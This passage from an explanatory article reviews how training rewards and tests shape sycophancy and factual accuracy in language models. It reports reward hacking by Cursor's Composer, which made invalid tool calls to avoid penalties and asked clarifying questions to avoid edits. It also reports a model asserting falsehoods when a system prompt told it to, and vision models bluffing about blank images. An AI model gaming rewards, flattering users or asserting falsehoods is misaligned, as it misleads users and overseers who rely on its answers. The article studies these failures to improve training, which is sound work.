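These adjustments can also overcorrect. A careful explanation makes an answer both longer and better, and the formula may attribute some of the improvement to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that randomised trials would give a clearer answer. More fundamentally, the adjusted score still measures approval, so it rewards anything else voters liked, such as agreement with their views or a false claim they found convincing. If two models write equally long and equally cheerful answers, style control does not favour the one whose answers are true.

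### A coding assistant that learns from its users

User reactions should reflect correctness better when users can test what they receive, as programmers can. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026 by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses. The company collects reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model and runs a set of tests before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours.

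In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The improvements are small, and the company doesn't report margins of error. The new version also responded about 10% faster, which could explain some of the drop in dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned two ways to earn reward without doing better work. It uses tools to read files and run commands, and the developers originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits dropped sharply until the developers changed the reward.

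Meta's thumbs-up predictions had the opposite bias, favouring long answers over clarifying questions. Each bias came from how the company turned reactions into a score, not from a settled preference among users for more or fewer questions. This supports the view that the design of a signal matters as much as the people who supply it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. This is convincing for code that crashes at once, but less so for hidden bugs, because users may keep an edit if they haven't noticed what is wrong with it. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a fault that appears a month later would come too late to affect that feedback.

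## Giving the training reward access to facts

Users can't mark down an error they haven't noticed, so a developer who wants a more accurate model can add a second reward that depends on the facts. Whether this works depends on its weight. Suppose one answer corrects a user's mistake and scores 1 for truth and 0.3 for liking, while another endorses the mistake and scores 0 for truth and 0.9 for liking. With a weight of $w_T$ on truth and $w_L$ on liking, the endorsement earns more when

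$$0.9\,w_L > w_T + 0.3\,w_L$$

which happens when liking has more than 1.67 times the weight of truth.

The table applies these scores to a model that endorses the mistake in 20% of its answers before training. It shows how often the ideal policy would endorse the mistake at β = 2, where a larger β means more pressure.

| Weight on liking | No truth signal | Truth signal with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
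| 1 | 45% | 10% |
| 1.67 | 65% | 20% |
| 3 | 90% | 55% |

In the bottom row, the truth signal prevents many false endorsements, but they are still nearly three times as common after training as before. A developer who compared only the two trained models would miss this increase and think the problem was under control.

A truth signal that is sometimes wrong needs more weight. If it classifies 80% of answers correctly, the correction scores 0.8 for truth on average and the endorsement scores 0.2. The gap is then 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect signal, and the endorsement gets the higher average reward whenever liking has more weight than truth.

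### A penalty for endorsing mistakes

Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction. They require that the trained model endorse a user's false belief no more often than the model did before training. Of the policies that meet this condition, they pick the one closest (in KL divergence) to what ordinary training would have produced. They prove (Theorem 6) that a developer can get this policy by subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of every answer that endorses the belief.

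The size of the penalty follows from the exact solution to the training objective. Let $m_1$ be the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's endorsements and $m_0$ the average over its corrections. If a share p of its answers are endorsements, ordinary training gives them a total weight of $p\,m_1$ and gives corrections $(1-p)\,m_0$. The penalty multiplies the weight of the endorsements by e^(−βλ). Their share therefore returns to p when $m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda} = m_0$, which gives

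$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the earlier example of the user with a cold, endorsing antibiotics earned 1 and correcting the user earned 0. The penalty is then 1 at any β, and the model keeps endorsing antibiotics 20% of the time. Without the penalty, that rate would rise to 40% at β = 1. The average reward from users is 0.2 with the penalty and 0.4 without it, so the developer gives up some approval. Every endorsement loses the same amount, so the penalty doesn't change how training ranks one correction against another, and the model can still learn to make its corrections clearer or kinder.

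The right penalty can depend heavily on the pressure. In another earlier example, corrections earned 1 and endorsements earned 0, except for one endorsement in 100 that earned 5. The formula gives no penalty at β = 1 and a penalty of 1.7 at β = 2. Corrections earn more on average at both values, so a developer who looked only at average rewards would not add a penalty in either case.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computing, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This protects much less, because it stops the average rate of endorsement from rising but the rate can still rise on individual prompts. Suppose, as before, that users can recognise their mistake on four questions out of five. At β = 1, endorsements fall on those questions enough to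 offset the rise on the rest, so the average stays just under 20% and the single penalty is zero. At β = 2, the penalty is only about 0.1, and the model still endorses 77% of the mistakes that users can't recognise.

Adding the penalty during preference training would also, at best, keep sycophancy at its starting level. The three small models that Yang and colleagues examined already abandoned correct answers more than half the time after supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues recommend starting earlier, with the choice of data for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

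Researchers disagree about when this habit begins. Yang and colleagues' models often gave way after pretraining alone. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 published checkpoints from five model families and found that pretrained models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every checkpoint from the later stages did. Either way, the habit is present by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before a penalty on the preference reward could have any effect.

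Yao and colleagues also found that when the objection named an alternative answer, most of the later checkpoints gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. Shapira and colleagues' theory predicts little amplification where a model's knowledge is firm enough to withstand the user's opinion. Confidence measured before the user objects may poorly predict whether a model's knowledge is that firm.

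### Recognising agreement

To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a language model, a small trained classifier or a linear probe could detect endorsement. A linear probe estimates a property of a text from a weighted sum of a network's internal activations.

Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman tested a similar penalty in their 2024 workshop paper, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They used a probe to detect signs of sycophancy inside a reward model and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. According to Shapira and colleagues, choosing the best of N drafts with the corrected reward made the answers less sycophantic. Best-of-N usually optimizes less strongly for the reward than a long run of reinforcement learning, so this was a fairly gentle test of the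 probe. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their own version of the penalty, and they leave its effect on the other benefits of preference training to future work.

Stronger pressure may lead the model to endorse beliefs in ways the detector misses. People can endorse a belief by implication or by choosing which facts to mention, and this is hard to distinguish from neutrality. Suppose a tenth of the endorsements in the cold example are worded too softly for the detector to catch, and the penalty is 1.

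| | Before training | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsements the detector catches | 18% | 16% | 5% |
| Endorsements the detector misses | 2% | 13% | 75% |
| All endorsements | 20% | 29% | 80% |

The developer would see the measured rate of sycophancy fall as the true rate quadrupled.

Reducing sycophancy too broadly can make a model less responsive to valid corrections. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats deference to users as one case of how models revise their answers in response to new information. The researchers removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. Sycophancy fell significantly and the models kept most of their other abilities, but they also responded less to corrections from reliable sources. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes the same risk. Shapira and colleagues' penalty should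 avoid this problem because it applies only where the user is wrong, but the problem would return if the detector misjudged who was right.

### Correcting the preference data

Developers can also correct the comparisons before training on them. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a version of DPO called F-DPO. Each answer is labeled as factual or false. If the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. If both have the same label, it keeps the original preference.

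F-DPO also gives extra emphasis to pairs in which one answer is factual and the other isn't. Its penalty for each pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function and m measures how far training has moved the policy towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. After any swap, Δh is 1 if only the chosen answer is factual and 0 otherwise. Here β has its usual role in DPO, so a larger value holds the policy closer to its starting point.

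Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100. If β is 0.1, a common choice, the training signal from a pair in ordinary DPO has half its maximum strength at the start of training and only about 5% once m reaches 30. With the extra term, the signal from a pair with one factual answer is almost at full strength at both points. Training therefore keeps pushing the policy towards the factual answer long after the signal in ordinary DPO would have become weak.

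The researchers began with about 80,000 pairs judged by people and models, and had GPT-4o-mini label every answer. They also had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three subtle errors. The final set had 45,000 pairs, of which 20,000 contrasted a factual answer with a false one. GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 0 to 10 for factuality and separately for helpfulness. The table gives averages for seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, calculated from the published scores.

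| | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality below 5, held-out prompts | 22.0% | 22.1% | 11.6% |
| Factuality below 5, AlpacaEval | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Helpfulness, held-out prompts | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Helpfulness, AlpacaEval | 8.2 | 8.1 | 8.2 |

On prompts like those in the training data, F-DPO roughly halved the share of unreliable responses and made the responses more helpful. On AlpacaEval, an outside set of 805 prompts, it had little effect. The results also varied by model. On the held-out prompts, the share of unreliable responses fell from 42.4% to 8.4% for Qwen3-8B but rose slightly for Gemma-2-2B, from 9.8% to 11.6%.

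GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so a model could do well by learning to match its particular judgements. GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated at 0.8 with human judgements on a sample, but they measure more than factuality. One prompt was a request for a guide to breaking a government agency's encryption. GPT-4o-mini gave the ordinary DPO model's compliant reply 1 out of 10 for factuality because the reply promoted illegal acts, and gave the F-DPO model's refusal 9. Some of F-DPO's gain on held-out prompts may therefore come from refusing harmful requests.

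TruthfulQA gives a cleaner measure because it has its own answer key. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on its multiple-choice questions from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. The gain shows that the model learned more from the labels than how to score well with GPT-4o-mini, though the paper reports this test for only one model.

Both parts of the method reduced unreliable responses. Across the five models for which the paper reports their effects separately, the average rate of unreliable responses on held-out prompts was 20% with ordinary DPO, 16% with swapping alone, 13% with the extra term alone and 8% with both. The extra term may work well without swapping because it also gives almost no weight in training to pairs in which the chosen answer is false and the rejected one is factual (Δh = −1).

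The labels don't distinguish degrees of accuracy, so a response with one small slip counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. A true statement that misleads by omission may count as factual. The labeller's errors matter more when they follow a pattern. If GPT-4o-mini consistently labelled a popular myth as factual, F-DPO would reverse correct preferences on that subject and then train especially hard on the reversed ones.

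Correct labels may not remove every source of sycophancy either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that a model trained with DPO becomes more sycophantic when the model that wrote the preferred answers is more sycophantic than the one that wrote the rejected answers. Selecting the pairs expected to raise sycophancy most had little more effect than selecting pairs at random. The effect therefore seems to come from small contributions across many pairs, so a developer couldn't remove it by deleting a few bad examples. Having one model write both answers in each pair would avoid the difference in sycophancy between the writers.

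### Combining imperfect checks

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) uses one model to write two similar summaries of a document. Two lightweight automatic metrics then score how well each summary matches the source. One compares the meanings of sentences, and the other estimates whether the source implies the summary. The researchers keep a pair for DPO training only if both metrics give the same summary the higher score. This filter removed 27% to 37% of pairs.

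If each metric picks the better summary 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the two disagree on 32% of pairs and are right on 94% of the pairs where they agree. Real metrics probably share some errors, which would make the gain smaller. Using a single metric sometimes made results worse. On one set of documents, using only the second metric lowered a DeepSeek model's consistency score from 89.1 to 85.6, while using both metrics and dropping disagreements raised it to 90.9.

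The next table shows results for one-sentence summaries of Reddit posts. AlignScore, a metric that the researchers didn't use in training, measured consistency with the source. GPT-4o-mini compared the summaries' overall quality on 500 posts. RLHF here means training on people's votes for which summary was better overall.

| Model | AlignScore, starting model | AlignScore, RLHF | AlignScore, new method | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against RLHF |
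|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 | 47% | 40% |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 | 47% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 | 43% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 89.1 | not tested | 90.9 | 41% | not tested |

Training on votes made the summaries less faithful in all three models, but GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, preferred them to the more faithful ones. Across this set and a set of news articles, the judge preferred the starting model's or the RLHF model's summaries in 10 of 11 comparisons. The reason it gave was that they had more detail; the new method had trained the models to leave out details that might be wrong.

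Ye and colleagues think the right balance between consistency and style may depend on how people will use the summaries. Leaving out a doubtful detail may do little harm in a one-sentence summary of a Reddit post, but in a medical answer that detail could be the one the user needs. AlignScore can't detect errors in the source, so these results concern whether summaries match their source more than whether they are true.

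### Checking each claim

A reward that only counts errors encourages a model to make fewer claims. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, set out to prevent this in summaries of hospital stays. A language model wrote eight summaries of the same patient records, and a second model checked each claim against the records. It marked claims as supported, contradicted or not addressed. Leaving out deductions for repetition and stock phrases, each summary's score was

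$$U = n_A - 3\,n_B - 0.5\,n_C + 0.25\,\min(n, 12)$$

where $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_C$ count the supported, contradicted and unaddressed claims and n is their total. A vague summary with four supported claims scores 5, even though it contains no errors. One with ten supported claims and two unaddressed ones scores 12, while one with fourteen supported claims and two contradicted ones scores 11.

Liu and colleagues then paired a high-scoring summary with a low-scoring one for DPO, but only if the two summaries differed by at most six claims in length. The preferred summary could contain no more than a very few contradicted claims, and the rejected one had to contain at least one claim that the checker labeled as contradicted with especially high confidence.

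The checker was poor at judging individual claims. Even when its confidence in a contradiction was especially high, it was right only 29% of the time, compared with about 8% for a claim picked at random. The method works because it compares the total number of claims marked as contradicted in each summary. In the average training pair, the checker marked 0.5 claims in the preferred summary and 4.8 in the rejected one, a difference that random errors are unlikely to produce.

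In summaries for 20 patients whose records the researchers had kept out of training, the share of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9%, as measured by the checker that had chosen the training pairs. The share fell from 11.6% to 6.4% when measured by GPT-4o, which had no part in training. The larger improvement under the first checker suggests that the model partly learned to satisfy that checker, so GPT-4o's figure is the better guide. The average number of supported claims per summary also rose from 12.0 to 14.6 by GPT-4o's count.

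Two researchers in medical text generation also preferred the new summaries when they compared 50 pairs without knowing which model wrote which. Of their 100 verdicts on overall quality, 51 favoured the new model and 19 the original, and on factual faithfulness the count was 56 to 18. Unlike most of the voters and annotators in the studies above, they had the patient's records beside the summaries. Ye and colleagues found that greater accuracy reduced approval, but this result suggests that approval doesn't have to fall when a method protects useful detail and the judges can check it.

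The gain was much smaller when Liu and colleagues fixed every detail of the analysis in advance and ran the model on records from 1,000 other patients. GPT-4o's rate of contradicted claims fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%, and the share of summaries with at least one contradicted claim fell from 58% to 54%. The number of claims stayed the same, so the model hadn't improved by saying less.

The researchers also repeated the training without the controls on length, repetition and number of claims.

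| Training pairs | Contradicted claims | Supported claims per summary | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.4% | 13.1 | 1.8% |
| Without the controls | 8.6% | 12.4 | 9.0% |
| Random pairs | 10.2% | 11.6 | 8.4% |

GPT-4o counted the claims, and the figures are averages over three training runs. Without the controls, the preferred summaries in the training pairs scored even better on the checker, but they made 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones. The model trained on those pairs became more repetitive and less accurate, so the controls improved accuracy as well as detail.

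A rubric can also stop a model from earning reward by evasion. It lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain, and a grader, usually a language model, awards points for each item. For the user with a cold, a doctor writing the rubric might assign 5 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat colds, 3 for advising against the leftover pills and 1 for sympathy. A reply that only suggests asking a pharmacist earns nothing for the first two items, and one that warmly endorses the pills earns at most 1 point.

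Rubrics protect only against mistakes their writers anticipated. A reply could earn all 9 points and still recommend a dangerous dose of a decongestant. A rubric can also directly reward agreement, as the supportiveness guide did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments.

### Reward models that check images

Researchers working on models that describe images encountered this problem early. A reward model that interprets an image poorly may reward a plausible detail that isn't in the image. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave the reward model extra information, such as image captions and the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Their model scored 60% higher than other models on a benchmark they built to detect invented details. The rerun of the QuALITY experiment similarly gave the reward model the missing story.

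In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators corrected the false parts of a description instead of choosing between two descriptions, and training then concentrated on the words they had changed. Corrections show which words were wrong, which a choice between two descriptions does not. Training on 1,400 corrected examples cut the model's rate of invented details by 34.8%. The resulting model did better than Sun and colleagues' model, which had learned from 10,000 human comparisons.

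A successor, *RLAIF-V* (2025), replaced the annotators with an open model. It splits each description into claims, uses the model to check each one against the image, and ranks the description with fewer rejected claims higher. The method is similar to what Liu and colleagues did with patient records, and it carries the same risk of rewarding descriptions that make fewer claims.

### Feedback after the consequences

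All of these methods need someone or something that can recognise the truth when the model answers. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the judgement instead. For example, a shopper may be pleased to hear that the cheapest product has the feature they want, but then receive it without that feature. If they rate the advice straight away, they are partly rating their own prediction of how things will turn out, which the model can influence by misleading them. Their rating depends much more on what they actually received if they give it afterwards.

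Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, so the researchers had a language model simulate what happened after the user acted on the advice, then collected the rating. They tried this with both reinforcement learning and DPO. In a study with real people, users of the model trained on hindsight ratings reached their goals more often and were more satisfied than users of a model trained on immediate ratings. Shopping suits the method well because a buyer soon finds out whether a product has the promised feature.

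Many mistakes never become obvious to the person who made them. The user with a cold may credit the antibiotics for their recovery and rate the advice even more highly a week later. To judge the advice properly, they would need to know that they would have recovered just as fast without the drugs. A simulation can show this, but only if the model running it has already learned that antibiotics don't treat colds.

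## Testing for more than approval before release

Putting facts into the reward doesn't guarantee an accurate model, so a developer also needs to test the trained model. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it launched the GPT-4o update. Standard benchmarks didn't show most of the accuracy the Oxford models lost as they became warmer.

A test changes what users get only if the developer uses the result to choose between versions, block a release or adjust the training. Suppose a developer has five versions of a model, which wrongly agree with users 6%, 9%, 12%, 15% and 18% of the time, and users give higher ratings to the versions that agree more. If the developer chooses by ratings alone, it releases the 18% version. If it first rejects every version above 10%, it releases the 9% version. If all five were above 10%, it would release none of them, and users would keep the previous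 model, which may be no better. Adjusting the training can produce a model that wrongly agrees less often, but the model may instead learn to pass the test and still wrongly agree with users elsewhere.

In discussions of testing, "multimodal" can mean using several kinds of measurement together, such as user votes, fact checks and confidence ratings. It can also mean testing models that take images, video or sound as well as text.

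### The same question, three ways

A tester can separate agreement from knowledge by asking each question with no opinion from the user, with a correct opinion and with a false one. For the user with a cold, the messages might be "Do antibiotics treat colds?" alone, then with "I don't think they do" added, then with "I'm pretty sure they do" added instead. The tester checks every answer against the correct one, asks the model to state its confidence, and separately records how many people approve of the answer. The table gives invented results for two models on 100 questions.

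| User's opinion | A: correct | A: confidence | A: approval | B: correct | B: confidence | B: approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 82% | 70% | 80% | 81% | 77% |
| Correct | 95% | 90% | 80% | 88% | 87% | 80% |
| False | 44% | 85% | 75% | 75% | 78% | 68% |
| Average | 73% | 86% | 75% | 81% | 82% | 75% |

People like the two models equally, and both are equally accurate when the test questions don't mention an opinion. But when the user is wrong, model A's accuracy drops by 36 points and model B's by only 5. Model A's better score when the user is right doesn't show that it knows more, since a model that just repeated the user's opinion would score 100% when the user was right and 0% when the user was wrong. The test needs both kinds of opinion because a model that contradicted everyone would get every question wrong when the user was right.

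Model A is also badly calibrated when the user is wrong, with an average stated confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 44%. Comparing averages is only a rough check, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others. A fuller test would group the answers by stated confidence and check the accuracy of each group.

With 100 questions, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so model B's small drop could be chance. Researchers often ignore this margin. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

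Real models can also improve on one measure and not on another. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, compares Claude Mythos Preview with the best earlier Claude model on each test. Correct answers on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, rose from about 46% to 70.2%. Honesty about questions with false premises rose only from 76% to 80%, though it had plenty of room to improve. The score on MASK, which tests honesty under pressure, stayed at 95.4%, already near the maximum. Someone who looked only at factual recall would overestimate how much the model had improved at dealing with mistaken users.

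### Which tests can block a release

Before the GPT-4o failure, only safety tests could block a release at OpenAI. The company also tested for invented facts and deception, but mainly to track its progress. In May 2025 it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches because of imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when an A/B test looked good. Under that rule, OpenAI could have stopped the GPT-4o update because expert testers were uneasy about it.

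By September 2026, OpenAI had added more tests that could block a model, but for different risks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that Astra had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced these tests and other controls because the model could carry out cyberattacks.

To test factual accuracy, OpenAI ran Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model. It measured whether Astra's answer contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Both measures are useful because a model could fix the flagged error and introduce another. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. However, the card's section on factual errors sets no maximum error rate, so readers can't tell whether a worse result would have delayed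 the launch.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 even though its tests found the model less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 more often followed system prompts that told it to assert things it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. The pressure came from instructions rather than a user's opinion, but the model still put compliance ahead of truth. However, it was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task, and releasing it may have been reasonable.

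Testing only for sycophancy can miss other problems that appear as sycophancy falls. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 and invented fewer facts, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The results don't show whether the tests caused the improvement, since Anthropic may have changed many things between the two models.

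A fixed limit on sycophancy also works better than a comparison with the previous version. Suppose a model wrongly agrees with users in 5% of 1,000 test conversations. The margin of error is about 1.4 points, so a rise to 6% in the next version could pass as chance. Five such rises would double the rate to 10% without any one release failing the comparison. A fixed limit of 7% would eventually stop the increase.

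### Counting guesses

Outside testers can't block a release, but their rankings influence which models people choose, and developers want to do well in them. AA-Omniscience, the test on which GPT-5.5 guessed so often, is a prominent example. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health and other fields. If C is the number of correct answers, I the number of incorrect ones and N the number of questions, the two main scores besides plain accuracy are

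$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{C - I}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{I}{N - C}$$

The net score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts a point for a wrong one, and gives nothing for declining to answer. A guess with probability p of being right therefore adds 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only if p is above 50%. Under the right-or-wrong reward described earlier, even a wild guess is worthwhile.

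The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or declining, on the questions it doesn't get right. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong and had a hallucination rate of around 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score 0%.

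The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 79 questions out of 100 correctly and 12 incorrectly, and declines 9. Its rate is 12 out of the 21 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 57%. If it then learns the answers to 5 of the questions it used to decline, it still makes 12 errors, but its rate rises to 12 out of 16, or 75%.

The hallucination rate now counts in a widely quoted ranking. According to Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the share of non-hallucinated answers a weight of 5%. If the index adds these up, the model in the example gains 0.5 points for its better accuracy and loses 0.9 for its higher hallucination rate. The net score doesn't have this flaw and would rise from 67 to 72.

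Averaging scores also lets a model make up for errors with strengths elsewhere. Artificial Analysis avoids this in another of its tests, which covers legal work, by giving no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion. A similar rule for chatbots would give no credit to a warm or well-organised answer that endorsed a dangerous mistake.

AA-Omniscience tests knowledge and restraint, so it can't replace a test in which the user expresses a false belief. Model A in the earlier table could do well on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis also publishes AA-PersonalityBench, a test of manner that scores 30 personality traits separately from correctness. Comparing the two results would show whether a model's manner had changed without its knowledge improving, but not whether the model gives way to mistaken users.

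### When the user misdescribes a picture

In tests, models often agree with a mistaken user about an image, even though the image gives them evidence that doesn't depend on what the user believes. In an example from *PENDULUM* (2025), a benchmark of misleading prompts about images, two models correctly count three football players in a photo, but both change their answer to two when the user hints at that number.

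*Flattery in Motion* (2025) uses videos to score models separately on how often they give in to a misleading user and how often they accept a valid correction after making a mistake. The researchers chose videos on which models often gave in, then kept only those on which the models also resisted valid corrections. This selection makes the benchmark demanding, but its error rates will be much higher than those for ordinary videos.

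Models also change their moral judgements of images when users disagree without offering new evidence. Rabby (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, reports average sycophancy of 33.5% to 42.9% for open models and 7.3% to 16.4% for proprietary ones. Changes from a right judgement to a wrong one were much more common than the reverse. Moral judgements are harder to mark than a count of football players, so these figures are better evidence of how easily models abandon a position than of their factual accuracy.

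Models that corrected more of their own mistakes in that study also introduced more new ones, which can lower overall accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a model judges 80 of 100 images correctly, and a user then disputes every judgement. If the model reverses 10% of its correct judgements and 20% of its incorrect ones, it ends with 76 right. If it reverses 30% and 70%, it corrects 14 mistakes instead of 4 but ends with only 70 right, because it had more correct judgements to lose.

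Rabby found that, with no additional training, a prompt asking the model to reason step by step from what is visible cut sycophancy from 27.0% to 0.7% on one benchmark and from 61.0% to 2.2% on another. This suggests that the models often had the visual information they needed but failed to use it when the user objected.

*To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) uses "visual sycophancy" for a different failure. Hong and Quan replaced images with blanks and asked nine open models questions about the images. Their measurements distinguished models that didn't detect the missing image from those that did but answered anyway.

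| Response to a blank image | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The model refuses to answer | 47.8% |
| The model registers the blank image but invents an answer | 28.1% |
| The model answers from the wording of the question alone | 18.6% |
| The model fails to register that the image is missing | 5.6% |

Hong and Quan count only the invented answers in the second row as visual sycophancy. The user states no false belief and only implies that there is something to see, so these answers are closer to bluffing than to agreement. They still matter for approval because 80% of them gave no sign in the text that the image was blank. Someone who rated them without looking at the image would have no reason to mark them down.

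In two model families, the rate rose with model size, from 25.5% to 40.1% between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-VL models tested and from 34.3% to 48.0% in Llama 3.2 Vision. But the rate was close to zero in the newer Qwen3-VL models, so making models bigger doesn't inevitably cause the problem.

Adding images has therefore created another way for models to be sycophantic without reliably eliminating the old one. To find out whether it makes sycophancy more or less common overall, researchers could have a user make the same mistake in two tests, one where the model sees a photo and one where it gets an accurate written description of that photo.

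### Reward models that neglect the picture

Training can make this worse if the reward model scores the text of an answer without using the image. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that multimodal reward models learn such shortcuts. The researchers trained a reward model on preference data with the images removed, and also removed images when testing reward models. The text-only shortcuts predicted people's choices surprisingly well on data like the training data, but failed on unfamiliar data.

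Suppose people comparing descriptions of photos usually preferred the longer one because it mentioned more of what was there. A reward model could predict most of those choices from length. If a policy learned to write long descriptions full of invented details, the reward model would keep rewarding them. A multimodal reward model may therefore receive the photo without checking the description against it, whereas the reward model in the original QuALITY experiment never received the story.

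A developer can test whether a reward model uses the picture by changing the picture and leaving the text alone. If the model scores "three players" above "two players" for a photo of three players, it should reverse that order when the tester substitutes a photo of two. If the order doesn't change, the picture isn't affecting the score. The check needs few resources, and a developer can run it before training a policy on the reward.

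The same weakness can affect models that act as judges in tests. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) studies small vision-language models that score how well a portrait matches a written description of a fantasy character. It examines the evidence in each judge's reasoning as well as the score, to detect bluffing. For instance, if the description mentions a scar that the image generator left out, a judge that relies on the text may praise the scar and give full marks. A test that used this judge's scores would reward the reliance on text it was meant to detect.

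### What language-model judges miss

Most of the tests above require reading thousands of answers, a job developers usually give to a language model. These judges can share the biases of the people whose writing and votes they learned from, and they also have biases of their own. Ulurmak and Kurban include evidence that judges favour their own output, and warn that using models to evaluate models adds uncertainty unless the results are checked against human judgements or known answers.

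A judge's bias towards pleasant answers would be particularly damaging in a sycophancy test. Suppose a plain model and a warm model each wrongly agree with users 10% of the time, and the judge misses 20% of the plain model's errors but 50% of the warm model's. Their measured rates would be 8% and 5%, so the developer would choose the warm model, believing it to be less sycophantic. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers, so a judge trained on similar human verdicts could plausibly do the same.

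Using questions with known answers reduces this risk. In a test with three versions of each question, the judge only has to decide whether the response matches the solution, which is much easier than deciding whether it is too agreeable. Questions without a clear solution still require judgement, but testers can at least have people check a sample of the responses, including the warmest and most confident ones.

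Length can distort test scores even when doctors write the criteria. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, awards points for items on a list, so a longer answer has more chances to score. OpenAI now takes off points for answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points for shorter ones. GPT-5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58.4 to 56.9 without this adjustment but trailed it by 56.5 to 58.3 with it. The ranking therefore depends on the size of the adjustment, which is partly a matter of opinion because some extra length is useful.

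### When the test becomes a target

A test loses value once developers train for it, as Goodhart's law predicts. If a developer adds thousands of examples in which the user writes "I'm pretty sure" before a false claim, the model may learn to resist that phrase but still agree with a user who only hints at the claim. Tests also stop distinguishing between models when most models score well, a problem called saturation. A study cited by Ulurmak and Kurban found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

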